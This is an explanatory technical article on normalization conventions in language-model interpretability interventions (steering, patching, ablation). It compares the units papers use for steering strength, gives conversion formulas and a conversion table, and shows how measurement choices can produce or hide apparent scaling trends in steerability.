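# Normalization conventions in interpretability interventions and whether results can be compared across papers

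## What are steering, patching and ablation, and where does a choice of scale enter?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers studying a language model work with its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between the input text and its prediction of the next word. They can read information from these vectors, but the model may not use all of it. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) studied attention heads, small components that move information between words, in seven language models. They ranked the heads by how well they could read a text's time horizon from each one, and again by how much the output changed when they interfered with it. The top tens of the two rankings had almost no heads in common.

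Researchers therefore also use interventions, in which they change an activation while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. Steering adds a vector to an activation. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a run on a different input. Ablation removes a single component's contribution. All three change a vector by an amount that must be expressed on some scale. Papers choose that scale in different ways, so the same reported number may describe quite different changes to the models.

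### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token position at a time. Neither part overwrites the vector. It takes a copy, normalises the copy, computes an output from it and adds that output back. The running sum at each token position is the residual stream. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) gives the rule for one layer as

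new h = h + F(Norm(h)),

where h is the residual stream and F stands for attention and MLP together. In most models the two parts act in turn, each with its own normalised copy, as *Selective Steering* (2026) spells out. After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and converts it into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

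Normalisation removes the length of the vector. The length, or norm, of a vector v is ||v|| = √(v₁² + v₂² + …), so (3, 4) has norm 5 and (30, 40) has norm 50. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Many newer models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Under RMSNorm, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13) before the gains. A layer's computation therefore depends on the direction of the stream and hardly at all on its length.

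### Three interventions on one prompt

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a pair of prompts that can illustrate all three interventions. A capable model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris".

To steer the model towards Paris, a researcher needs a steering vector v. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) built one by averaging the residual stream over sentences about Paris and subtracting a neutral baseline. While the model runs on the Colosseum prompt, the researcher adds a multiple of v at a chosen layer:

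h′ = h + αv.

Researchers choose the coefficient α freely, and the added vector has length α·||v|| for positive α. Papers express α in different units, and the difference can be large. In the model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered, the norm of the residual stream was about seven times that of the steering vector.

Patching needs two runs. The researcher first runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved one:

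h′(Colosseum) = h(Louvre).

If the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. The two prompts have the same grammar, language and type of question, so swapping the activation of a component that handles only those will have no effect. The researcher repeats the swap for each layer or component of interest.

For ablation, think of the stream as a sum of everything that the components have written into it. Let a be the output of one component, say the MLP in layer 10. The researcher takes a out and puts a reference value r in its place:

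h′ = h − a + r.

Here r may be zero, the average of a over a dataset, or some other value. If the model no longer answers "Rome", the component mattered for at least part of the task, but an ablation can also break the answer by damaging the model's ability to process English.

Each formula adds a difference Δ to the stream. In steering Δ is αv, in patching it is h(Louvre) − h(Colosseum), and in ablation it is r − a. The researcher sets the length of Δ directly only in steering. In patching and ablation, the length comes from the model's activations, which makes the choice of scale easy to overlook. The researcher's choice of the second prompt or of r still determines that length.

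### Two ways to score the effect

The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If the unmodified model gives Rome a logit of 16 and Paris 12, the logit difference is 4, which makes Rome e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as Paris. If a patch changes the logits to 13 and 14, the difference falls to −1, so the effect of the patch is −5. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this score most when scores disagree, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. Adding 2 to a logit, however, can raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where the probability started. The logit difference covers only two tokens, so a patch that pushes "Milan" above both cities can leave it at 4. A patch that merely damages the model can also pull it towards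 zero.

KL divergence compares the whole prediction before and after. With P as the unmodified distribution over next tokens and Q as the modified one,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

summed over all tokens x. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. Take a model that gives Rome 90% and, to keep the sum short, one other token 10%. If an intervention turns this into 50% each, the KL divergence is 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. With P and Q swapped it is 0.51, so even here a paper has to give the order. KL divergence would register the rise of "Milan", along with every other shift, whether or not it has anything to do with landmarks.

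### Why length matters although every layer normalises

The length of an added vector matters even though each layer discards the length of its input, because the addition comes before the normalisation. Adding a steering vector (0, 10) to a stream with only two entries, (100, 0), gives (0.995, 0.100) after scaling to length one. Adding the same vector to a stream of (800, 0) gives (0.9999, 0.0125). The steering component that reaches the next layer is about an eighth as large, although the coefficient has not changed. The effect of an added vector therefore depends on its length relative to that of the stream, and the natural measure of this is the relative strength, ||αv|| / ||h||.

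Normalization also affects ablation. Suppose one component wrote the 40 in a stream of (30, 40). Scaling the vector to length one turns the 30 into 0.6. If ablation first sets the 40 to zero, the same scaling turns the 30 into 1.0. The ablation therefore removes one component's output and also amplifies the rest for every later layer.

Relative strength matters because the norm of the residual stream changes from layer to layer. Measurements from 2023 showed that in GPT-2 XL it grows by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a factor of about 8.3 over the model's 48 layers (1.045⁴⁸). If the stream starts with a norm of 100, a vector of norm 10 has a relative strength of 10% at the start and 1.2% at the end, so a researcher who wants 10% at the last layer needs a coefficient more than eight times as large. A vector added early is diluted in the same way. As *Towards Understanding Steering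 Strength* (2026) notes, it persists to the output through the additive connections, but later layers add increasingly large outputs to the stream. Those layers may also respond to the vector by writing more in its direction, so the roughly eightfold drop in relative strength applies only to the original addition and doesn't measure the final effect on the text.

The growth is probably related to normalisation itself. A layer receives only a normalised copy of the residual stream, and it is hard to determine from that copy how long a new vector must be to cancel an earlier one exactly. Writing new vectors a few per cent larger than the old ones is easier. In GPT-2 XL, MLPs in the later layers gave steadily larger outputs even for random inputs of equal size, so at least part of the growth comes from the trained weights. The growth also does not look like a defect that one could simply correct.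 *The residual growth landscape*, a survey of 43 open models, forced the norm to grow evenly in nine of them, and eight became worse at predicting text.

### Norms in newer models

The eightfold figure for GPT-2 XL is mild by the standard of some newer models. Gupta and Shenk measured the average norm at the last token of their prompts, after every layer. Their figures imply the following relative strengths for an added vector of norm 10:

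| Model | Norm, first layer | Norm, last layer | Growth | Relative strength, first layer | Relative strength, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.7 | 3,015.6 | 192× | 64% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.5 | 670.2 | 90× | 133% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 1,452.6 | 139× | 95% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 16.7 | 1,887.4 | 113× | 60% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 93.1 | 136× | about 1,400% | 11% |
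| Gemma2-2B | 89.9 | 423.9 | 5× | 11% | 2.4% |
| Pythia-12B | 85.8 | 585.1 | 7× | 12% | 1.7% |

The same vector is fourteen times as long as the stream at the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and one three-hundredth as long at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Model size does not predict how much the stream grows, either here or across the 43 models of *The residual growth landscape*. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that a fixed coefficient would therefore be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. Even in Gemma 2 2B, where the stream grows little, *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that large coefficients lowered accuracy on a knowledge test when applied in early layers.

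Vectors extracted from a model with larger activations tend to be longer. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports steering vectors with norms above 10,000 in Gemma-3, up to about 1,150 in Qwen-3 and below 25 in Llama-3.2, although the three models have residual streams of similar width. A longer vector does not have a proportionally larger effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that vectors were 15 to 30 times longer in Gemma than in Mistral, but adding them shifted Gemma's intermediate predictions less.

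Growth figures depend heavily on how they are measured. For Qwen3-1.7B, *The residual growth landscape* gives 2,747×, while Gupta and Shenk give 192×. The same paper gives 510× for GPT-2 XL, where a rate of 4.5% per layer would imply eightfold growth. That rate covers only layers 5 to 41 and leaves out the first token, so the eightfold figure is an extrapolation to the whole network. The range of layers matters just as much. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found growth of only 4.4× in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed, despite a rate of 33% per layer. Including the first token can also distort an average, because its norm can be far larger than those of the other tokens. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, report that it spikes at 310× in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and at 11× in layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b.

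Norms also vary from prompt to prompt within a single layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this variation in seven models at three quarters of each model's depth. They divided the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token by its mean. Averaged across ten collections of text, this ratio was 6–9% in the Llama and Qwen models and 52.7% in Gemma-2-9B. Suppose a researcher adds a vector whose norm is 10% of the average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector's norm is 10.9% of the prompt's own norm for a prompt one standard deviation below the average, and 9.3% for a prompt one standard deviation above. In Gemma-2-9B the corresponding figures are 21% and 6.5%, a threefold difference, though the paper would report a single strength.

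Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the wide variation to Gemma's design, which normalises the output of each attention and MLP part as well as the input. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) found variation of only 5–13% per layer in Gemma-2-2B, which has the same design, on questions and answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Gemma-2-9B had shown 51% on prompts from that benchmark. The two measurements differ in both model size and the token used, and nobody has yet separated the two effects. Size can certainly matter within this family. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest single number in any activation was about 1,700 in Gemma-2-9B and 158,000 in Gemma-2-27B. A researcher who works with a Gemma model therefore has to measure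 that model's norms on the prompts and tokens of the experiment.

### What every experiment must fix

Before an experiment on the Colosseum prompt can yield a number, the researcher has to settle six things:

- the unit of strength, such as the length of the steering vector or the length of the stream;
- the layer at which the change takes place;
- the token positions that it affects, from the last token alone to the whole prompt;
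- the replacement value, which for a patch means the second prompt and for an ablation means zero, an average or something else;
- the score, such as the logit difference between Rome and Paris or the KL divergence over all tokens;
- the selection rule, meaning how the researcher arrived at the reported layer and strength, and on which data.

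## In what units do papers report steering strength?

A researcher who steers a model can keep the direction of the steering vector and give it any length. *FearCaut-Qwen* writes the addition in a form that keeps the two apart:

h′ = h + α · ρ · v/||v||.

The fraction v/||v|| is the steering vector scaled to length one. The reference length ρ is the unit, and the coefficient α is the number of units the researcher adds. Readers therefore need to know ρ to tell how strong "α = 2" is. Most conventions in the literature are different choices of ρ.

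### The length of the steering vector

Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on a contrasting prompt and adds a multiple of the difference, v, to the activation h. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the method does not rescale v, so its length depends on the two prompts. The reference length is then ||v||, and the formula shortens to h′ = h + αv. With a coefficient α of 5, the added vector has length 100 if v has length 20, and length 300 if v has length 60.

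Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, removed part of this variation. Their method, usually shortened to CAA, averages the difference over hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice answers. They built one vector for each of seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, among them sycophancy and refusal. The vectors came out with different norms, so they standardised the norms across behaviours before multiplying. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to four models and spelled out one way to do this. At each layer, let m be the average norm of the behaviours' vectors. Every vector then becomes

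ṽ = (m/||v||) · v.

Suppose a layer has two such vectors, with norms 20 and 60. Then m is 40, and the rescaling doubles the first vector and shortens the second by a third. A coefficient of 1 now adds a vector of norm 40 for either behaviour, instead of the difference measured in the data.

Neither paper equalises norms across layers. Panickssery and colleagues wanted to keep a "natural norm" given the activations they had sampled. One unit of steering can therefore be much larger at a late layer than at an early one, and they acknowledge that this may have skewed their choice of the best layer. Yao and colleagues conclude that the same coefficient does not produce the same displacement in CAA as in Activation Addition.

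*FearCaut-Qwen* went back to each vector's own norm and gave a reason for it. The study steered Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, towards fear, to find out whether it would then flag earthquake-damaged buildings as unsafe more readily. The steering vector is the average activation on threatening scenes minus the average on neutral ones. A coefficient of 1 therefore carries the average neutral activation exactly onto the average fearful one:

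μ(neutral) + 1 · (μ(fear) − μ(neutral)) = μ(fear).

A coefficient of 0.5 moves the average neutral activation half the distance measured in the data. This is vector-relative scaling, with the same arithmetic as Activation Addition. *FearCaut-Qwen* adds this interpretation of the coefficient and reports the norms that a reader needs to work out the size of the change. The interpretation is lost when CAA rescales vectors to a common norm, because a vector doubled in length moves the average neutral activation twice the distance measured in the data.

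### The length of the residual stream

Residual-relative scaling takes ρ from the stream that the vector joins. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does so separately for every token:

h′ = h + α · ||h|| · v/||v||.

A coefficient of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation at that token. The paper tested coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on each of its three models.

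Raj uses an average over the layer. Let r be the mean norm of the unsteered activations at that layer on a set of calibration texts. The relative strength of a CAA vector is then

η = |α| · m / r.

Raj steers with α and reports η next to it. This adds a vector of the same length at every token, whereas per-token scaling adds a longer vector where the activation is longer. Both papers would report a strength of 10% as 0.1, but the vectors they add would differ for two tokens with activation norms of 80 and 120. Per-token scaling adds vectors of length 8 and 12. Scaling by the layer's average norm of 100 adds a vector of length 10 at both tokens, which is 12.5% of the shorter activation and 8.3% of the longer one.

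The gap is about that small for most tokens, but the first token's much larger norm can widen it. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the first with norm 3,000 and the rest with norm 10. The average norm is then 39.9, and a vector at 20% of that average has length of about 8, or 80% of an ordinary token's norm. A layer average is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says whether it includes the first token.

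### Spread and peak along the direction

Two other conventions look at how far activations ordinarily extend in the direction of the steering vector. Inference-Time Intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful, normalises the direction and multiplies it by σ, the standard deviation of the activations along it:

h′ = h + α · σ · v/||v||.

If the activations vary along the direction with a standard deviation of 4, a coefficient of 5 adds a vector of length 20. The unit therefore scales with how much activations vary along that direction. Yao and colleagues note that it also scales with the overall size of the activations, since doubling every activation doubles both σ and the length of the added vector. The method changes the outputs of selected attention heads before they reach the residual stream, so h in this formula is a head's output. Dividing the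 added length by the norm of the residual stream would compare quantities from two different places in the network.

The other convention comes from work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions, called features. For each token, an SAE gives every feature an activation, a number for how strongly the feature is present. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared SAE features with other steering methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. They multiplied a vector of length one by a steering factor f and by the largest activation they had on record for that concept:

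h′ = h + f · a_max · v/||v||.

A factor of 1 adds the feature at about its highest recorded activation. For a direction that does not come from an SAE, the activation is the dot product of h with that direction.

A maximum depends on how much text was searched to find it. Wu and colleagues took the SAE maxima from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, and the other maxima from their own evaluation texts, so a factor of 1 may correspond to a rarer peak for one method than for another. This has little effect on their ranking, because they tried 14 factors and used the best one for each method and concept, but it would matter to anyone who copied a factor from the paper. One method in the benchmark, a trained steering vector, also keeps its learned length instead of being scaled to length one, so its factor multiplies that length as well.

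### A fixed length or a fixed rise in loss

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used two conventions. To compare steering methods on nine topics in Gemma-2-2B, they varied a scale α equal to the length of the added vector, so ρ = 1. When they steered toward London with their own method, scales above 160 made the model write only about fashion shows and art exhibitions there. It is hard to tell from this number how strong the intervention was. Against the norms that Gupta and Shenk measured in the same model, a length of 160 would be 178% of the stream's norm at the first layer and 38% at the last, and Chalnev and colleagues steered at layer 12, between those two layers. A fixed length is also the only choice of ρ here that does not adjust when all activations grow by the same factor.

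Earlier in the same work they needed a fair strength for each of 50,000 steering vectors. They reasoned that a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others, so that vectors of equal length would disturb it unequally. For every vector they therefore searched for the coefficient that raised the model's cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token, by 0.5:

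loss(α) = loss(0) + 0.5.

With natural logarithms, a rise of 0.5 in loss means that the model gives the actual next token about 61% of its former probability, as a geometric average (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). The researcher fixes the rise in loss and searches for the vector length that produces it. Vectors in two directions can therefore have very different lengths, and the convention is meant to allow this. No formula gives the length from the rise in loss, so a paper that uses this convention has to report the lengths it found. It must also name the texts used to measure the loss, because the same vector can raise the loss by different amounts on different texts.

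### Converting between units

The label "norm-relative" can refer to the norm of the steering vector, the norm of the activation at each token or the average norm of the layer. "Relative strength" is also ambiguous, since it means a fraction of each token's own norm in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* and a ratio to the layer average in Raj's paper. Readers need to check the formula to know which norm a paper uses.

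Once ρ is known, the conversion takes one step. The length of the addition is |α| · ρ, and dividing by the norm of the stream gives

relative strength = |α| · ρ / ||h||.

For a plain multiple of the steering vector, ρ is ||v||, so

relative strength = |coefficient| × vector norm / residual norm.

Solving for the coefficient gives the reverse conversion, which Raj used to apply the same relative strength of 0.20 at seven depths in each of four models:

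|coefficient| = relative strength × residual norm / vector norm.

*FearCaut-Qwen* reports that at layers 22 to 24, the average norm of the residual stream ran from about 244 to 391, and the norms of the steering vectors ran from 33 to 59. Each steered layer needs its own conversion, but the paper gives only these ranges and doesn't pair the norms by layer. Dividing the low ends gives 244/33 = 7.4, and dividing the high ends gives 391/59 = 6.6, both close to the paper's own figure of roughly seven. One residual-relative unit is therefore about seven vector-relative units in this model.

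The study chose a coefficient of 0.5 in vector-relative units, which adds a vector of length 17 to 30, a relative strength of about 7%. At that setting the model flagged 75.7% of the unsafe buildings, up from 27.0%. A reader who mistook the 0.5 for a residual-relative coefficient would add a vector seven times as long, or 3.5 times the length of the average difference between threatening and neutral scenes.

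Before turning to buildings, *FearCaut-Qwen* tested the vector by having the model sort pictures into four emotional classes, where chance accuracy would be 0.25. Average accuracy over the classes fell from 0.61 without steering to 0.34 and 0.37 at the larger coefficients of 1 and 2, which correspond to relative strengths of about 14% and 29%.

### Which reference length to prefer

*FearCaut-Qwen* argues for vector-relative units because a residual-relative unit would be about seven times larger than any contrast in its data. Adding a vector that large would push the activations far outside their range in training and break the model's output. Accuracy collapses at much smaller strengths, which supports this concern. But the concern applies only to a coefficient of 1, and a researcher who prefers residual-relative units can get the same intervention by setting the coefficient to 0.07.

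The choice of unit affects which coefficients a researcher tries. *FearCaut-Qwen* tested 0.5, 1 and 2 in each direction. In residual-relative units, even 0.5 would have been far too strong. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used a grid from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In *FearCaut-Qwen*'s model, that grid would have skipped the setting that worked, because its first step goes from no steering to 0.7 contrasts.

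The better argument for vector-relative units is that a coefficient between 0 and 1 moves the average activation to a point between two averages that the researcher has observed. Individual activations may still end up unlike any observed, and equal coefficients can have different effects. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, steering by half the fear contrast left the model usable, but steering by half the sadness contrast made it answer "sadness" for at least 98.6% of the pictures, with accuracy at about chance.

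Vector-relative units also require a vector with a meaningful length. One of the directions that Wu and colleagues tested is a principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. Its computed length is one whatever the data. Other methods change the vector's length while computing it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* removes the components of its vector that lie in directions shared with other concepts, which can shorten the vector but never lengthen it. The paper compared four methods of finding a direction and used residual-relative scaling to add vectors of equal length for all four.

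The main argument for residual-relative units is that normalisation makes an added vector's effect on the next layer depend on its size relative to the rest of the stream. The ratio of the vector's size to the stream's can change from layer to layer and from model to model. When it does, the same vector-relative coefficient gives a different relative strength at each site, while a residual-relative coefficient still gives the same one. Both units would carry over between two models if the only difference were that one's activations were ten times larger, because the vector and the stream would grow together.

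Raj's results offer some support. Across 56 steering settings in four models, greater relative strength tended to accompany a larger rise in loss on Wikipedia text (rank correlation 0.82) and a larger drop in accuracy on school mathematics problems (0.57). Raj does not report these correlations for the raw coefficient, so we can't tell how much converting to relative strength improves the prediction.

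Equal relative strength does not guarantee equal effect either. Raj took 1,176 measurements at a relative strength of 0.20, each time steering one behaviour and recording how much the probability of another changed. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths. Raj concludes that relative strength helps separate where a researcher steers from how hard, but that every model still needs its own settings.

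Residual-relative units are the better default for comparing papers, because they can describe any added vector and account for the size of the residual stream. They do not show how the addition compares with the contrast in the data. Readers can calculate either comparison if a paper reports both the vector norm and the residual norm.

### Interventions without a matching unit

Some methods change an activation without adding a vector of chosen length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compared its own method with two that interpolate, Linear-AcT and SEA, and one that rotates, Angular Steering. It notes that they have no setting comparable to a steering coefficient. Interpolation moves the activation part of the way towards an edited version T(h):

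h′ = (1 − λ)h + λT(h).

With weight λ, the change has length λ · ||T(h) − h||, so a weight of 0.5 can mean a large change for one token and almost none for another. Rotation turns the part of the activation that lies in a fixed plane. If that part has length p, turning it through an angle θ moves the activation by 2p · sin(θ/2). When p is a tenth of the activation's norm, a 60° turn moves the activation by 10% of its norm, and a half-turn, which gives the largest possible change, moves it by 20%.

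*FearCaut-Qwen* also multiplied the activations of up to 256 selected neurons by factors from 0 to 2, so the size of the change again depends on the neurons' original values. No setting in any of these methods directly controls ||h′ − h|| / ||h||, but a researcher can measure it afterwards and report it.

Removing a direction completely needs no unit, because the operation subtracts the part of h that lies along v/||v||, and the length of v cancels out. Yao and colleagues describe a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues that added a vector at its original length to cause refusals, and normalised the same vector before removing its direction to suppress them. Reproducing that study requires the vector's norm for the additions but not the removals.

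### Conversion table

The table converts each convention into relative strength for a positive coefficient α, where n is the norm of the steering vector, m is the common norm after equalising, and r is the norm of the residual stream at the point of intervention. The third column gives the coefficient that produces a relative strength of 10% in an invented example with r = 300, n = 40, m = 50, σ = 10 (measured in the residual stream) and a_max = 60. The added vector has length 30 under every convention.

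| Unit | Relative strength | α for 10% | What the paper must report besides α | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector's own norm | α · n / r | 0.75 | n and r at every steered layer | Activation Addition, *FearCaut-Qwen* |
| Common norm across behaviours | α · m / r | 0.6 | m and r at every steered layer; n to recover the contrast in the data | Panickssery and colleagues, Raj |
| Residual norm, per token | α | 0.1 | that the scaling is per token; r to recover the length | *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* |
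| Residual norm, layer average | α, on the average norm | 0.1 | r, and the texts and tokens in the average | Raj, as a reported figure |
| Standard deviation along the direction | α · σ / r | 3 | σ, and the norm of the activations at the same site | Inference-Time Intervention, on attention heads |
| Maximum activation | α · a_max / r | 0.5 | a_max for each feature, the texts behind it, and r | Wu and colleagues |
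| Fixed length | α / r | 30 | r | Chalnev and colleagues, in their comparison of methods |
| Fixed rise in loss | length found by search / r | no formula | the rise, the texts, the length found for each vector, and r | Chalnev and colleagues, in calibration |
| Angle or interpolation weight | measured change / r | no formula | the average length of the change, and r | Angular Steering, Linear-AcT, SEA |

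## Can the choice of units create a finding that is not there?

Suppose that in two models, each percentage point of relative strength (the length of the added vector as a percentage of the residual stream's length) adds 0.2 to the logit difference between Paris and Tokyo. The steering vector is 12% as long as the residual stream in one model and 27% as long in the other. A researcher who adds each vector with a coefficient of 1 will measure a gain of 2.4 in the first model and 5.4 in the second, and could report that the second is more than twice as easy to steer, even though the whole difference comes from measuring strength by the coefficient instead of relative to the residual stream.

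The two percentages are the extremes that Yuqi Wu, Shengming Zhao and Jie Chen measured across five Qwen3 models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an audit of how measurement choices affect claims about language models. In their experiment, steerability appeared to rise with model size, but the rise disappeared under stricter measurement, though units alone had not produced it. Other studies have reported that steering weakens with model size or breaks down at a certain depth, and most omit the norms a reader would need to rule out a similar problem.

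### A rise with model size that disappeared

The audit covers 17 open models from five developers, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To study the effect of size, Wu, Zhao and Chen used the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Following common defaults, they first added each concept's steering vector at its original length, with the same coefficient and at the same layer in every model, and measured how much the probability of the concept's first token rose. The gain grew with each increase in model size, a pattern a paper might report as an emergent ability.

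Wu, Zhao and Chen built this pipeline as a demonstration, and they note that the steering literature does not claim such a rise. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) is at least one paper that comes close. Billa also added raw difference vectors and measured the probability of a single token. Across five Pythia models, the average gain went from 0.011 at 160 million parameters to 0.037 at 6.9 billion, which Billa describes as a roughly 3.4-fold increase. The averages for the three models in between are 0.038, 0.022 and 0.030, so there is no overall increase without the smallest model. Raw vectors also differ greatly in length within one model. Ten that Billa lists for Gemma-2-2B have norms between 2.4 and 149. Over 27 concepts, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.96 with off-target KL, meaning that longer vectors tended to disturb unrelated text more.

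For the stricter version, Wu, Zhao and Chen scaled every vector to a fraction of the residual norm and scored it by how much it raised the log-probability of the target concept, say Paris, relative to that of a control concept, say Tokyo. A concept passed if its own vector raised this difference, the control concept's vector lowered it, and random vectors did neither.

They first applied this test at a hand-picked setting, two thirds of the way through the network, with an added vector as long as the stream. Then, for each model, they tried three layers and five strengths, picked the best combination on 18 of the 24 concepts and scored it on the other six, rotating the groups until every concept had been used for testing.

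| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, fixed layer and strength | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Pass rate, held-out selection | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Average effect, held-out selection | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

A reader who saw only the first row could conclude that steerability collapses in larger models. That row already uses comparable, residual-relative units, but its hand-picked strength and layer were poor choices. The strength was very high. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector 35% as long as the residual stream was enough to turn a short story into the word "Parisian" repeated over and over. The layer was too shallow for every model, since held-out selection always chose the layer at 80% of the depth. That was the deepest layer tested, so a deeper one might have done better.

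The first row of pass rates, unlike the second, appears to rest on an initial set of eight concepts. Each concept would then account for 12.5 percentage points, so some of the jumps in that row may be sampling noise.

### Which choice produced the rise?

The first pipeline differed from the last in its units, its score and its way of choosing layer and strength. To separate the effects of these differences, Wu, Zhao and Chen ran four combinations of units and operating point, all with the stricter score and the same 24 concepts. The slopes in the table are the change in average effect per doubling of model size.

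| Score | Units | Layer and strength | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | raw | fixed | rises at every step; no slope or interval |
| First-token probability | any other combination | | not reported |
| Target against control | raw | fixed | +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62) |
| Target against control | residual-relative | fixed | no significant trend |
| Target against control | raw | held-out | no significant trend |
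| Target against control | residual-relative | held-out | +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05) |

With the stricter score, even raw units at a fixed operating point gave no significant trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that the rise needed all three choices together and that correcting any one of them removes it. Their results support the claim about correcting a single choice only for the score. Testing it for units would require a run that keeps the first-token probability and changes only the units, which the decomposition does not include. Even for the score, the evidence is weak, because the interval for raw units at a fixed point includes zero by only 0.02.

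The measured norms also make it unlikely that units are the only cause. The ratio of vector length to stream length had no clean relation to model size, so units alone should produce an irregular curve. A steady rise would require some other factor that changes steadily with size. The audit justifies residual-relative units in its methods section by saying that the residual norm grows with model size, but its results show the norm going up and down across the Qwen3 models.

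The score could plausibly explain the rise in Qwen3, because the gain in probability depends on the starting point. A vector that multiplies the odds of "Paris" by 20 raises a probability of 0.1% to about 2%, but one of 10% to 69%. If larger models gave the target word a higher starting probability, they would show larger gains even if the vector shifted their logits by the same amount. A first-token score also rises when a vector makes the model more likely to name any city, and subtracting the score for Tokyo removes much of that effect. Nobody has tested either explanation.

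### How strong is the evidence against a trend?

In the main analysis, which used six test prompts per concept instead of the decomposition's three, the slope was again +0.31 per doubling, with a 95% interval of −0.11 to +0.73. The range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters covers about 4.5 doublings, so the upper limit would mean a rise of 3.3 over the whole range, compared with an average effect of 12. Wu, Zhao and Chen say they cannot exclude a moderate increase, and estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

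Even this interval is probably too narrow for a claim about model size. It comes from resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it doesn't account for how much the slope might change with other models. The Qwen3 models are separate training runs, and their average effects rise from 9.4 to 17.2 and then fall to 6.9. An ordinary regression through the five averages gives almost the same slope, 0.30, with an interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3. More concepts would do little to narrow that interval, so testing the trend requires more models.

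The decomposition supports the same conclusion. Its interval for residual-relative units and held-out selection is about eight times as wide as the one in the main analysis. Wu, Zhao and Chen attribute the difference to using fewer prompts, but halving the number of prompts should widen an interval by a factor of about 1.4 at most.

Adding Qwen3-32B, which had an effect of 4.9, to the regression changes the slope from positive to about −0.7. Wu, Zhao and Chen had good reason to leave it out, because they tested the larger models on a coarser grid with a minimum strength of 50% of the residual norm, compared with 25% for the smaller ones. The effect was significantly positive in all five models from 24 to 72 billion parameters, so steering still works at that size. But we can't tell from these data whether steering gets easier, gets harder or stays the same as models get larger.

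### The opposite finding in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, reported that steering gets weaker as models grow. They applied CAA to refusal in the 7B, 13B and 70B models, tried every layer and recorded the largest change in the share of questions on which the model refused. They summarised the result as

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x),

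where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. It has three fitted constants and only three models to fit, so the close match does not test whether the decline is exponential. Nearly all of the decline lies between 7B and 13B.

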